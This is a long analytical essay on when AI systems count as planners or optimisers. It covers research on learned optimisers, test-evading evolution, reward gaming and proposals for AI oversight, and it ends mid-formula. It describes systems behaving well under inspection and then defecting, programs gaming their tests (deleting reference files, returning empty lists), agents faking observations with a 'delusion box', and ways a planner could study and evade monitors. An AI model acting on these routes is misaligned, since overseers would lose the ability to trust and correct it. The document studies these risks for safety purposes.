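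The proposers' underlying fear is strong optimisation in some consistent, unsafe direction. Their definition rests on the assumption that search is enough to make a system's aims consistent. They acknowledge this assumption in a footnote, and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that consistency.

### Demski's objection

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* partly in reply to this definition. He argued that the definition rightly excludes the bottle cap but also excludes much more powerful things, such as plants. It even excludes a missile that steers by formula, although the missile may contain both a model and a target.

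Demski goes further in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, where he considers two kinds of trained system. A "mesa-searcher" searches for ways to achieve its objective. A "mesa-controller" is any system that steers effectively towards an objective, whether it searches, reacts like a thermostat or has memorised what works. He says the two are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because the consequences are the same.

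The usual reply is that a system without search is unlikely to be effective at the wrong thing, because a network probably would not memorise excellent strategies for a goal it never trained on. If a searcher has the wrong goal, its ordinary search will find good ways to achieve it. A system of memorised responses would be equally dangerous only if a great many of those responses were wrong in the same direction.

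This is a good reason to worry more about searchers, but Demski has an answer. A real network compresses its responses into rules instead of memorising each one, and a rule that works throughout training may give the wrong response elsewhere. A system can also combine knowledge of its goal with knowledge of the world without comparing any options, as the program that minimises (x − 3)² by setting the slope to zero does. If you change the 3 to a 7, it finds 7 just as accurately, with no search or further training. That program can achieve the wrong goal as easily as the right one because its goal is stored separately from its method.

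It is also hard to say where search ends. Demski describes a series that starts with checking every possible strategy, then moves to searches that use shortcuts and to methods such as Newton's, which improve an answer step by step. Next are calculus, which finds the answer directly, decision trees, which reach an answer through a few branching tests, and finally lookup tables. He sees no obvious place to draw a line and proposes to include them all.

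Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that "mesa-controller" would then cover any highly competent policy, so people could simply call such systems capable. Demski accepted part of this and added that the system must not be "totally myopic". A program that answers each question as well as it can, without regard to what happens later, isn't steering the world toward any outcome, even if some of its answers are bad. He said he wasn't sure how to define myopia.

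Another possible criterion in the same essay is whether a system represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world. If it doesn't, finding one bad habit gives little reason to expect others that serve the same end. If it does, training can improve the system's score by adding to its knowledge without changing the objective, which is how a deceptive system might develop. Demski thinks this criterion may be easier to build a theory on, but doesn't want it to replace the broader one.

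### Degrees of agency

Ngo prefers graded criteria to a single test. He also doubts that "explicitly represented" is clear enough to use, since it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He instead breaks goal-directed agency into six traits, each a matter of degree:

| Trait | A system that has it | A system that largely lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model that predicts everything except the effects of its own output |
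| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A program that can only break a question into smaller questions |
| Consequentialism | Chooses a plan by the value of its results | One that follows fixed rules whatever the result |
| Scale | Takes account of distant and long-term effects | One that cares only about the room it is in |
| Coherence | Pursues the plan it judges best as a unified whole | One with conflicting goals, as people often have |
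| Flexibility | Changes its plans when circumstances change | One that carries out a plan made elsewhere and can't revise it |

On this scheme, a calculator probably has none of the six traits. A satnav is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers round traffic jams, and it may have slight traces of some of the other traits. A highly intelligent question-answering system might have very little agency. Ngo thinks these traits have to develop in training and don't come automatically with intelligence, though he expects commercial pressure to favour training that produces them.

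The label "model-free" reassures him very little, because he expects that if people create a generally intelligent system by model-free training, it will plan with an implicit model anyway. Bush and colleagues found that the box-puzzle network forms plans that influence its moves, which offers some support for his view, though on a tiny scale.

A system could also have all six traits and still be safe if its goal was to remain under human control, because agency in Ngo's sense describes how a system pursues its aims, and how dangerous it is also depends on what those aims are. The scheme's weakness is that it gives no way to combine the six scores. It's unclear, for example, whether a system that plans very well but only an hour ahead is safer than one that plans badly a decade ahead.

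### Knowing what power is for

Joe Carlsmith's scheme focuses on what a system's model of the world contains. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he is concerned with systems that combine three properties, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out. The first, advanced capability, means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power today, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. The second, agentic planning, means making and carrying out plans based on models of the world. The third, strategic awareness, means that those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

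Carlsmith suggests questions that help identify the third property, strategic awareness, such as whether the system could say what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. A strategically aware system can answer about as well as a human and uses the same knowledge when it plans. He accepts that strategic awareness comes in degrees.

The scheme excludes a route planner, even though it plans, because its model contains only roads and traffic. The scheme also avoids some of the difficulty of inspecting a network, because Carlsmith requires only that a system have the relevant models or come so close that the difference wouldn't affect our predictions of its behaviour. A system that behaved in every respect like a planner would therefore count as one, even if nobody could find a search inside it. This seems sensible for judging danger, but it means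 that "planning" here describes behaviour more than mechanism.

A system that meets all three conditions isn't necessarily dangerous. Carlsmith makes two further claims, that some capable systems will have the wrong aims and seek power to achieve them, and that this could happen on a scale that permanently disempowers humanity. The three conditions identify systems for which those claims would matter.

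### Rules for regulators and companies

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) base a legal proposal on a version of the argument from foresight. The proposal covers "long-term planning agents", which produce plans and prefer the ones they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't allow developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, because no test could establish that they are safe. A test is dangerous if it gives an agent a real opportunity to escape control, and without that opportunity it may be uninformative, because a capable agent could recognise the test and behave well.

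This scheme makes the time horizon a condition, which fits the calculation with the grid. But it still needs a measure of capability, and testing for that runs into the same problem. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest relying partly on the resources used to build a system, such as computing power.

The EU's AI Act already uses computing power in this way. It counts a general-purpose model as having high-impact capabilities, and so as a possible source of "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in 2025 to help developers comply, lists the capabilities that they should consider when they look for such risks. These include long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising, as well as a model's ability to reason about itself, including whether someone is evaluating it,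 and its ability to evade human oversight.

The Code lists planning as one item among many. Whether a model comes under scrutiny at all depends largely on the amount of computing used. A developer can also assess a model's planning from its behaviour, without finding out whether the network contains a model of the world or searches over it.

Companies mostly judge risk by capability in their own frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, based on the harm a model's abilities could cause. It treats long-range autonomy as a subject for further research. The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to the argument from foresight, because it includes levels for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model is aware enough of its situation, and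 stealthy enough, to undermine human control.

Applying a capability threshold is easier than establishing how a network reaches its decisions. If a model can help someone build a weapon, it hardly matters whether it planned the answer or remembered it. But capability tests are less reliable when the danger comes from the model itself, because the model might have reasons to do badly on them. Measuring computing power avoids this problem, but it is a crude guide to how much a network plans. The box-puzzle network is tiny and plans a little, while a far larger network might not plan at all.

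### The same five systems under each scheme

The schemes classify some familiar cases differently. Ngo discusses the satnav himself, but most of the other classifications apply the definitions to cases that their proposers didn't consider in this form.

| System | Hubinger and colleagues: does it search for an explicit objective? | Demski's broader version: does it steer effectively, beyond the present moment? | Ngo: how agentic is it? | Carlsmith: does it have all three properties? | Cohen and colleagues: is it a capable long-term planner? |
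|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Hardly: it reacts only to the present temperature | Almost not at all | No | No |
| Route planner | Yes, by design | Doubtful: the driver does the steering | Slightly | No: it knows nothing about power | No: it plans single journeys |
| Natural selection | By analogy: nothing stores the objective | Yes in its effects, but it looks no further than present success | Hardly: it makes no plans | No | No |
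| Box-puzzle (Sokoban) agent | Arguably | Yes, within the puzzle | Slightly: it plans, but on a tiny scale | No | No |
| Language-model agent with tools | Unknown without looking inside | Yes, if it completes long tasks | To a degree that varies with its training and task | In part | Possibly, depending on its training and goals |

The thermostat causes no real disagreement. The route planner does, because it searches over a model, the feature that worries Hubinger and colleagues, and is still harmless. Such search is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. Hubinger and colleagues would point out that people built the planner's search and chose its objective, so it isn't a *learned* optimiser and has no hidden aim. The other schemes give further reasons why it is harmless: it has no information about its overseers, has no goal that outlasts the journey, and only makes suggestions.

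Natural selection causes the opposite difficulty. Most of the schemes exclude it because it involves no planning or foresight, yet it is far more powerful than anything else in the table except perhaps the last entry. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as an optimiser when they compare it with training, but they warn that the comparison wouldn't hold up under close scrutiny. Their definition requires a stored objective, and nothing in nature stores an objective such as "leave more descendants". Demski's broader version covers the effects of selection more naturally. Selection favours whatever reproduces now but can build up an adaptation over a million years, so whether it passes his test for myopia depends on a definition he hasn't given.

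The schemes classify the box-puzzle agent differently because they use different criteria. The agent develops several routes and keeps one, which may be enough to count as search. But nobody has found an objective represented inside it that scores each route, so it only partly meets the 2019 definition as written. These details make no difference for Carlsmith or for Cohen and colleagues, because the agent's world contains only walls, boxes and targets, and even a perfect planner there would have nothing to hide from anyone.

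Language-model agents are the most important case, and the uncertainty about them comes mainly from a lack of evidence. Many can competently describe what would happen if an AI system resisted shutdown, because they have learned from text that discusses it. But Carlsmith's scheme also requires a system to use that knowledge when it plans, which a good description doesn't establish. The rat experiments suggest a way to test this. Researchers could tell an agent that its operators will review one type of action and not another, then see whether its plans change before anyone has corrected it for either. If they change, the agent is using a forecast of its overseers' behaviour. If they don't, it may lack such a forecast, or it may have recognised the experiment.

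## Can a process that uses no model be just as dangerous?

Most of these schemes exclude natural selection, yet it produced the plague and keeps producing bacteria that survive our antibiotics. Like the planners in the argument from foresight, a direct-acting process can sometimes get past precautions and behave well under inspection, even though it has no model of the precautions or the inspectors.

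### Bacteria on a giant plate

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, built a dish measuring 120 by 60 centimetres to film bacteria evolving resistance. They filled it with strips of jelly. The outer strips contained no antibiotic, the next ones contained a low dose, and the dose then rose tenfold with each strip towards the middle. The table gives doses as multiples of the smallest amount that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing.

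| Antibiotic | Doses from the edge to the middle | Time to adapt to the top dose | Increase in resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim | 0, 3, 30, 300, 3,000 | 10 days | 10,000-fold |
| Ciprofloxacin | 0, 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 | 12 days | 100,000-fold |

The bacteria spread through the drug-free strip and stopped at its border. Eventually a mutant appeared that could grow at the dose in the next strip, and its descendants spread through that strip to the following border, where the same thing happened. None of the bacteria had any information about what lay ahead.

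The gene that mutated most often encodes the enzyme that trimethoprim attacks, as biologists would expect. But three genes that they had not classically linked to the drug also mutated repeatedly, and many of those mutations probably broke the gene. When Baym and colleagues disabled the same genes in ordinary bacteria, resistance increased. Someone using the existing literature to plan a route to resistance could easily have left those genes out.

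Selection favoured mutants that were resistant enough and in the right place, rather than the most resistant ones. Some highly resistant mutants arose behind the advancing front, where less resistant relatives blocked their way. When the researchers moved a few of them ahead of the front, they grew at doses that had stopped those at the front.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, presented at a conference in 1996, applied a similar process to electronics. He used a chip whose cells a computer can rewire, and evolved a circuit in a corner of 10 by 10 cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out a steady five volts for one and zero for the other. Engineers would normally use a clock to time the tones, but Thompson's circuit had none, and a signal crosses each cell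 in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones vary. Many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. Thompson's program started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored the difference in its output. It then bred a new set of 50 from the better strings, with two or three random changes in each. No circuit in the first generation could do the task. By generation 3,500 the best circuit looked perfect, and its last occasional errors disappeared around generation 4,100. The 5,000 generations took 250,000 trials of five seconds each, or about two weeks of testing, and covered a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible circuits.

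Thompson then held the output of each cell constant in turn to find out which cells mattered, and only 32 did. Some of these had no path of connections to the circuit's output, yet holding one of them constant severely damaged performance. He suspected that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects between neighbouring cells, but he didn't establish which.

Chip designers model these cells as switches that are either on or off, and they suppress everything else the silicon does. A search over that model could not have found this circuit, because the model leaves out effects the circuit needs. Trials on the real chip included those effects automatically.

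The drawback was that the circuit depended on its surroundings. It worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the best circuit to a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and evolution needed another 100 generations to repair it.

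These results matter for safety because precautions are also based on models. A lock or a software permission stops the actions its designer thought of. A planner that shares the designer's model of the world will look for weaknesses that appear in that model, while a process that tries actions in the real world can find a weakness that isn't in anyone's model.

### Harm that no part of the system planned

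Something similar happens when the trials consist of running software. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty code by evolving it, gives a higher score to versions that pass more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that when researchers used it to repair a sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list. This version passed the tests because nothing in an empty list is out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched some stored files. One version deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors got perfect scores. No version of the code contained a representation of the test or of what the experimenters wanted.

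*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a problem that is harder to notice than deleted files. Suppose a news service scores its recommendation program by how accurately it predicts what readers will click. The program can score higher by predicting better or by making its readers easier to predict, for example by driving away everyone with varied tastes. The designers want only the better predictions, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

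Designers often rely on the program being short-sighted here. If it learns only from the current click, it isn't rewarded for how its recommendation changes tomorrow's readers. Krueger and colleagues say the incentive to change readers is then present but hidden from the program, and they wanted to know what would reveal it.

One of their tests reduces the problem to two actions. An agent can "defect" or "cooperate", and its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

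| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the present round but lowers the agent's reward in the next round by 1. Cooperating stands for any behaviour that changes the agent's circumstances to its later advantage, such as driving away awkward readers. The researchers made the agents learn from the present reward alone, so the agents ought to defect, and those trained in the basic way almost always did.

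Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best, much like the outer process in the capture-the-flag program. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 a round, and one that always defects earns −½, so the outer process copies the cooperator. No agent has compared a present loss with a later gain, and the outer process compares scores without forecasting anything.

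A fault like this can appear even without an outer process. In three of five runs, agents using Q-learning kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, although they too counted only the present reward. Such an agent usually repeats its last action, so the rewards it mostly receives are 0 for cooperating twice in a row and −½ for defecting twice in a row. It attributes the higher reward to its present action, although the previous action caused it.

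The researchers also simulated a news service in which showing an article increases a reader's interest in its subject, and readers who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, and it changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so weaker ones apparently couldn't exploit their influence on readers. The simulation shows that a stronger training method can produce a different kind of behaviour even when the designer leaves the score unchanged. It doesn't show how much real services change their readers, because the researchers built that possibility into the simulation.

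Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applies similar reasoning to the inside of a single network in what it calls the behavioral selection model. On this account, training strengthens whatever internal patterns lead to rewarded behaviour, and it doesn't separate patterns that lead to the same behaviour. A habit of flattering the people who give the scores, an aim of scoring well and a long-term plan to gain influence could all receive the same scores. Planned deception is therefore one of several possible results of selection, and a system can be harmful without it.

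How much harm to expect depends on what training selects for. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that natural selection makes organisms selfish because they compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. It concludes that these systems are likely to be submissive, flatter their users and confirm them in unrealistic beliefs, and that there is no reason to fear they will want to dominate anyone. This may understate the risk of domination, since a system can need resources for a useful task as well as for a selfish one. But flattery is also a harm, and selection can produce it without any plan. More training doesn't necessarily help. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, notes that systems cheat more on an imperfect score the more strongly they are optimised for it.

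### A good answer from a system with no aims

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* attributes the danger to the quality of a system's answers. The essay tells a story about a language model that has no wishes and no memory from one question to the next. The model's owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends some online shops. When he asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that would prompt the same model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

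The owner reads the program and decides not to run it. If he had run it, it might have crashed or placed a dozen orders. In the worst case, one copy of the model detects that the copies are uncoordinated and writes code to organise them. The improved program improves itself further and spreads to other computers, until the whole system is a powerful agent pursuing paperclips. Nobody trained the model to build agents, and it had no goal of building one. Training made it good at finding answers that work, and an agent is a very effective way to get paperclips.

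Forbidding particular answers doesn't help much in the story. If the owner tells the model not to call itself, its answer is to call a different model instead. The essay's title calls the search for the best answer a tiger because the danger comes from the search, and agents are only the means by which it does damage.

This is an argument by illustration, and it depends on somebody running code that the owner wisely did not run. It also isn't quite a case of a process without a model, because the essay concedes that the language model "conceived of what the result of the program would be", so it made a forecast and chose its answer accordingly. The story does challenge the third step of the argument from foresight, which requires a system to have an unwanted aim. Here the aim comes from the request, and the user wanted paperclips.

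One could also object that a network trained to imitate ordinary text should give ordinary answers. The essay partly agrees, saying that nothing trained the model to give answers so much better than its examples. The objection is weaker for systems that developers train further by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers for working rather than for being typical.

### What trial and error cannot do

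People who worry mainly about planners can accept most of this and still argue that trial and error is easier to stop. It needs many attempts, most of them fail visibly, and it can't adapt to a precaution before encountering it.

Both physical experiments support this reply. Baym and colleagues ran a second version in which the bacteria had to go straight from no drug to the top dose, which was 3,000 times the usual limit for trimethoprim or 2,000 times for ciprofloxacin. The bacteria never spread into the top dose. Some partly resistant mutants appeared at the border, where the drug had seeped across and the dose was lower, but their descendants got no further. The bacteria could cross if there was a strip with an intermediate dose, unless that dose was also too high.

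Thompson had the same difficulty in an earlier attempt. His scoring then measured only whether the output was above or below the threshold between "on" and "off", and evolution made no progress. It succeeded once the score rewarded very small improvements. In each case the process could achieve a lot as long as every step brought some benefit, but it couldn't get past steps that brought none. A planner with a good enough model could, because it can accept a useless intermediate stage to reach a useful later one.

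The failures were also easy to see, because an oscilloscope showed the output of Thompson's circuits throughout the experiment. Even the best circuits had obvious faults for thousands of generations, so anyone who wanted to stop the experiment would have had plenty of warning.

### Cheap and numerous trials

The reply relies on attempts being slow enough for people to respond. Suppose that one random trial in a million happens to find a way round some precaution. The chance of finding it at least once in N trials is

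1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ

This is about 22% for the 250,000 trials that Thompson ran, and 95% for three million. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If that many systems each made one attempt a minute, they would reach three million attempts in five hours. The formula understates what selection can do, because selection builds on partial successes instead of starting over each time.

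With enough trials, a process without foresight can even produce systems that behave well under inspection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how the researcher Charles Ofria bred digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the copying rates started to rise again because the organisms had evolved to avoid copying themselves quickly during the test.

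Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying themselves, so they passed the test and sped up afterwards. When he gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped them up. An organism that skips them half the time has an even chance of passing.

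From the outside, this looks like a treacherous turn. According to the fourth step of the argument from foresight, a direct-acting system would have to get caught to learn how to avoid being caught, and that happened here. The test caught and deleted a great many organisms, which left more room for those it couldn't catch. The population therefore came to behave as if it knew about the test, even though no individual organism had learned anything.

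### Failures that nobody notices

Some malaria parasites have similarly evolved to evade a medical test. The usual rapid test for the most dangerous kind of malaria detects a protein called HRP2, and parasites that have lost the gene for it can escape detection. A patient with a negative result may get no treatment, so those parasites survive and spread.

Feleke, Reichert and colleagues tested 12,572 people with malaria symptoms at 108 clinics near Ethiopia's borders (*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, 2021). They estimated that tests for HRP2 would miss 9.7% of infections because the parasites had lost the gene for it, and 14.9% in the region of Tigray. The World Health Organization advises countries to change their tests when the figure passes 5%. The DNA around the missing gene was nearly identical from one parasite to the next, which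 suggests that a single deletion had spread recently and fast. Feleke and colleagues think the policy of treating only patients who test positive drove the spread.

Selection of this kind can go from negligible to serious quite suddenly. As an invented example, suppose that one parasite in 1,000 escapes the test and leaves twice as many descendants per generation as the others. Then

odds of escaping after n generations = (1 ÷ 999) × 2ⁿ

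After five generations about 3% of parasites escape the test, and after ten about 51% do. A clinic that counted only positive tests would record fewer and fewer cases and might conclude that its programme was succeeding.

*Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* found that parasites without these genes were already circulating in 2009, before the tests came into wide use. The parasites may therefore not have needed a new mutation to escape the tests, because some could already do so. This weakens the claim that trial and error can't get past a precaution it has never met. It can't prepare for one, but a large and varied population may, by luck, already contain a variant that gets past it.

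*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a population of AI agents could evolve towards unsafe behaviour even while each agent meets its own safety requirements. If agents compete on speed, for instance, those that skip optional checks will tend to win, and the cautious ones will gradually disappear. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this change.

### When the process produces a planner

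A direct-acting process can also escape its limits by producing something that doesn't share them. Natural selection can't cross a gap in which every intermediate step is harmful, but it produced humans, who can. It gave mammals a concern for their young rather than an understanding of genes. Humans then built societies that, in the words of *Optimality is the tiger*, operate "much too fast for evolution to control", and that use what evolution gave them for their own purposes.

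AI training has the same structure. Gradient descent adjusts a network by trial and error, yet the network that learned to solve box puzzles forms plans before it moves. People who watch the training see a slow process with many visible failures, and may not realise that the latest network can plan ahead. The reply about trial and error then applies only to the training, not to the trained network.

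AI systems increasingly help to design their successors, which could speed this up. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models systems that generate and select their own variants, and finds that if they learn well enough, they can adapt faster than ordinary selection allows. If their objective or the way they evaluate themselves is mistaken, they may also reach the bad behaviour sooner. For now, people have a lot of control over this process. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that humans will, at least at first, decide which systems get computing power and therefore which lines of descent grow.

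### Different dangers, different safeguards

Limiting the number of trials and making each failure visible helps against a process that learns by trial and error. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarises proposals of this sort, which a team including researchers from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research published in April 2026. The proposals would control when AI systems may copy themselves and change the selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. Limiting trials does much less against a process that plans with a model, because it may need only one attempt.

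Baym's bacteria overcame an antibiotic dose that rose in steps, but not the same dose given all at once. This suggests introducing a strong precaution at full strength instead of tightening a weak one each time something gets past it. With a planner, a more pressing concern is how much it can learn about the precaution beforehand, because even a strong one may fail if the planner has had time to study it.

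Tests also need different kinds of protection. Ofria solved his problem by giving up the separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Developers can similarly monitor systems in real use, and keep some checks out of training so that training can't select for passing them. A planner could still guess that such checks exist, and might behave well while waiting for a better opportunity. Its good behaviour in real use is therefore weaker evidence, and people also have to limit the harm it could do if it is waiting.

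Designers can also remove the reward for a harmful strategy without knowing what the strategy is. Krueger and colleagues did this by moving their agents around a set of identical environments, so that an agent that invested in changing one of them left the benefit to the next agent. Cooperation in the two-action test fell almost to its normal level, but the method didn't work well in the simulated news service.

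Some measures help against one danger and increase the other. Letting a system practise in realistic conditions, with people watching, reveals the faults of a trial-and-error process early, but it also shows a planner how those people respond.

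## Does an explicit model make a system easier to oversee?

A planner's model can also help people oversee the planner. For example, if a car plans its route before leaving, a passenger can check the route and object to a road that floods. This isn't possible with a process that learns by trial and error, because it produces a route only by driving it.

But having a model doesn't make a system readable. MuZero's internal states are lists of numbers that need not resemble a chessboard, so a person reading one of its plans would learn little. Researchers have therefore looked for designs in which the model helps the people in charge at least as much as it helps the system.

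### Checking a plan before it runs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking what an AI system is about to do against a separate model that people can inspect, even if the system itself is unreadable. In this design, a world model predicts the effects of the system's output, a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier tries to prove that the output meets the specification according to the model. If the verifier can't find a full proof, it may still put an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

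Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The tank holds 50 units of water, and the specification requires it to stay between 10 and 100. The system plans to pump in 4 units an hour for ten hours. Nobody knows exactly how much water people will use, but in the model it is always between 2 and 5 units an hour. At the lowest use, the tank gains 2 units an hour and ends at 70. At the highest, it loses 1 unit an hour and ends at 40. Any other pattern of use keeps the water level between these two cases, so the verifier can approve the plan without predicting exactly how much water people will use.

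Dalrymple and colleagues recommend handling human behaviour this way because they doubt that a model of people could be both accurate and readable. But someone has to choose the limits well. If the model includes the possibility that firefighters might draw 20 units an hour, the tank could fall below 10 within three hours, and the verifier would reject the plan. If the model leaves out fires, the verifier will approve the plan, but the proof won't cover a fire.

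The paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: the assumptions lie hidden in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against known ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
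| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they simplify the laws of physics soundly |
| 5 | None: the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The learned models in MuZero and Dreamer would be at level 1. They are explicit because a designer gave each program a separate part for prediction, but that part is as hard to read as the rest of the network.

Engineers already build and check models of this sort for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But a bridge has a narrow purpose, and a collapse is much easier to define than harmful advice from a chatbot, because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances.

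An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can allow for errors. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps should meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand, this is 99% over ten steps but only 37% over a thousand steps.

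The error rate has to hold for the steps the plan takes, but a search can find the situations where a model is wrong, as the controller that made fireballs vanish in *Doom* showed. Suppose a verifier's model wrongly clears one harmful plan in 10,000. If a system submits 10,000 different harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. Operators would therefore need to treat repeated rejections as a warning instead of letting the system keep trying.

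Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if one could, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument shows at most that a machine could have such a model, whereas the proposal needs one that people can check. Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model makes them explicit. An engineer can notice that fires are missing from a written list of assumptions, but would struggle to notice the same omission by inspecting a network's weights.

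### Extracting a model from the agent

Richens and colleagues suggest another source for the model, the agent's own choices. A sufficiently capable agent's choices encode the probabilities of its environment, so people could extract those probabilities and use them to make the agent safer. The extracted model would improve as the agent did. The method also needs only the agent's behaviour, so an outside inspector could apply it to a company's system without seeing the network.

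The experiment used an environment with 20 states. A control panel with 100 on/off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Nobody could list all the states for a software agent working on the internet. The method also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which an agent on the internet can't do. Cifuentes relaxed this assumption, but only for goals that refer to the true state. The theorem guarantees little about rare accidents, which matter a great deal for safety.

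The procedure also relies on the agent pursuing the goals that the inspectors set. An agent with a reason to mislead them could press the wrong button and so introduce errors of its choosing into the extracted model. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover what an agent believes, even where those beliefs are false, if the agent acts nearly optimally by them. That would help inspectors understand an agent that is honestly mistaken, but not a deceptive one, because it would not be pursuing the goals they set.

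### Keeping the model and leaving out the agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI" instead of an agent. The system would explain what it observes and answer questions, but wouldn't pursue goals in the world. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

The design has two components. One is a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and the other works out answers from those theories, each with a probability. Because several theories may fit the data, the system should take all of them into account instead of relying on the most likely one.

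For example, an AI agent might ask to install an update on a hospital's computers. Suppose the Scientist AI gives a 70% probability to a theory on which the update has a 1% chance of causing a serious failure, and 30% to a theory on which the chance is 40%. The overall risk is

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.127

or about 13%. If the hospital accepts at most 5%, the Scientist AI blocks the update, although the likelier theory would have allowed it. Bengio and colleagues call this use a guardrail. They also want the system to help human scientists, and eventually to help people build more capable AI safely.

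A system that only predicts can still influence the world if people act on its predictions. A forecast that a candidate will lose an election might discourage her supporters from voting. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking what would happen in a world where the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect on anything. A second copy could also check each answer and withhold it if publishing it would influence events in an unacceptable way.

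The Scientist AI paper argues that more computing power should make the system safer, because the training objective has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. The paper sets out a research plan, so it supports this claim with argument, not with tests of a finished system.

However, a short program can turn a good predictor into a planner. Suppose a company considers ten actions a month over six months, which gives a million sequences. The program uses the predictor to estimate the profit from each sequence, carries out the first action of the most profitable one, and repeats the process the following month. This is model predictive control, the method that Zhu described for machines. Although the predictor only makes predictions, the company's whole system contains a model, uses it to compare sequences of actions, and acts on the result.

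If the most profitable sequence includes bribing an inspector, the program will start carrying it out unless someone also makes it check for harm. The proposal would still help, because any bad aim would come from the program or its owner, where people can look for it, rather than being hidden inside the predictor. But people would also have to control who may run such programs, which the predictor's design can't do.

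### The delusion box

An agent's goal can refer to the world or only to the signals it receives about the world. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed why this matters with a thought experiment, the "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its own observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes how it works:

1. The agent chooses an action and, at the same time, a setting for the box.
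2. The environment responds to the action with an observation.
3. The box alters the observation according to the setting.
4. The agent receives only the altered version, and computes its success from that.

Suppose the observation includes a reward between 0 and 1. The agent can set the box to show a reward of 1 every time, whatever happens outside. Without the box, it earns an average of r, which is less than 1. The agent isn't sure at first that the box exists, so let P be the probability it gives to this. The value of each choice per step is then

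using the box: at least P

not using it: at most rP + (1 − P)

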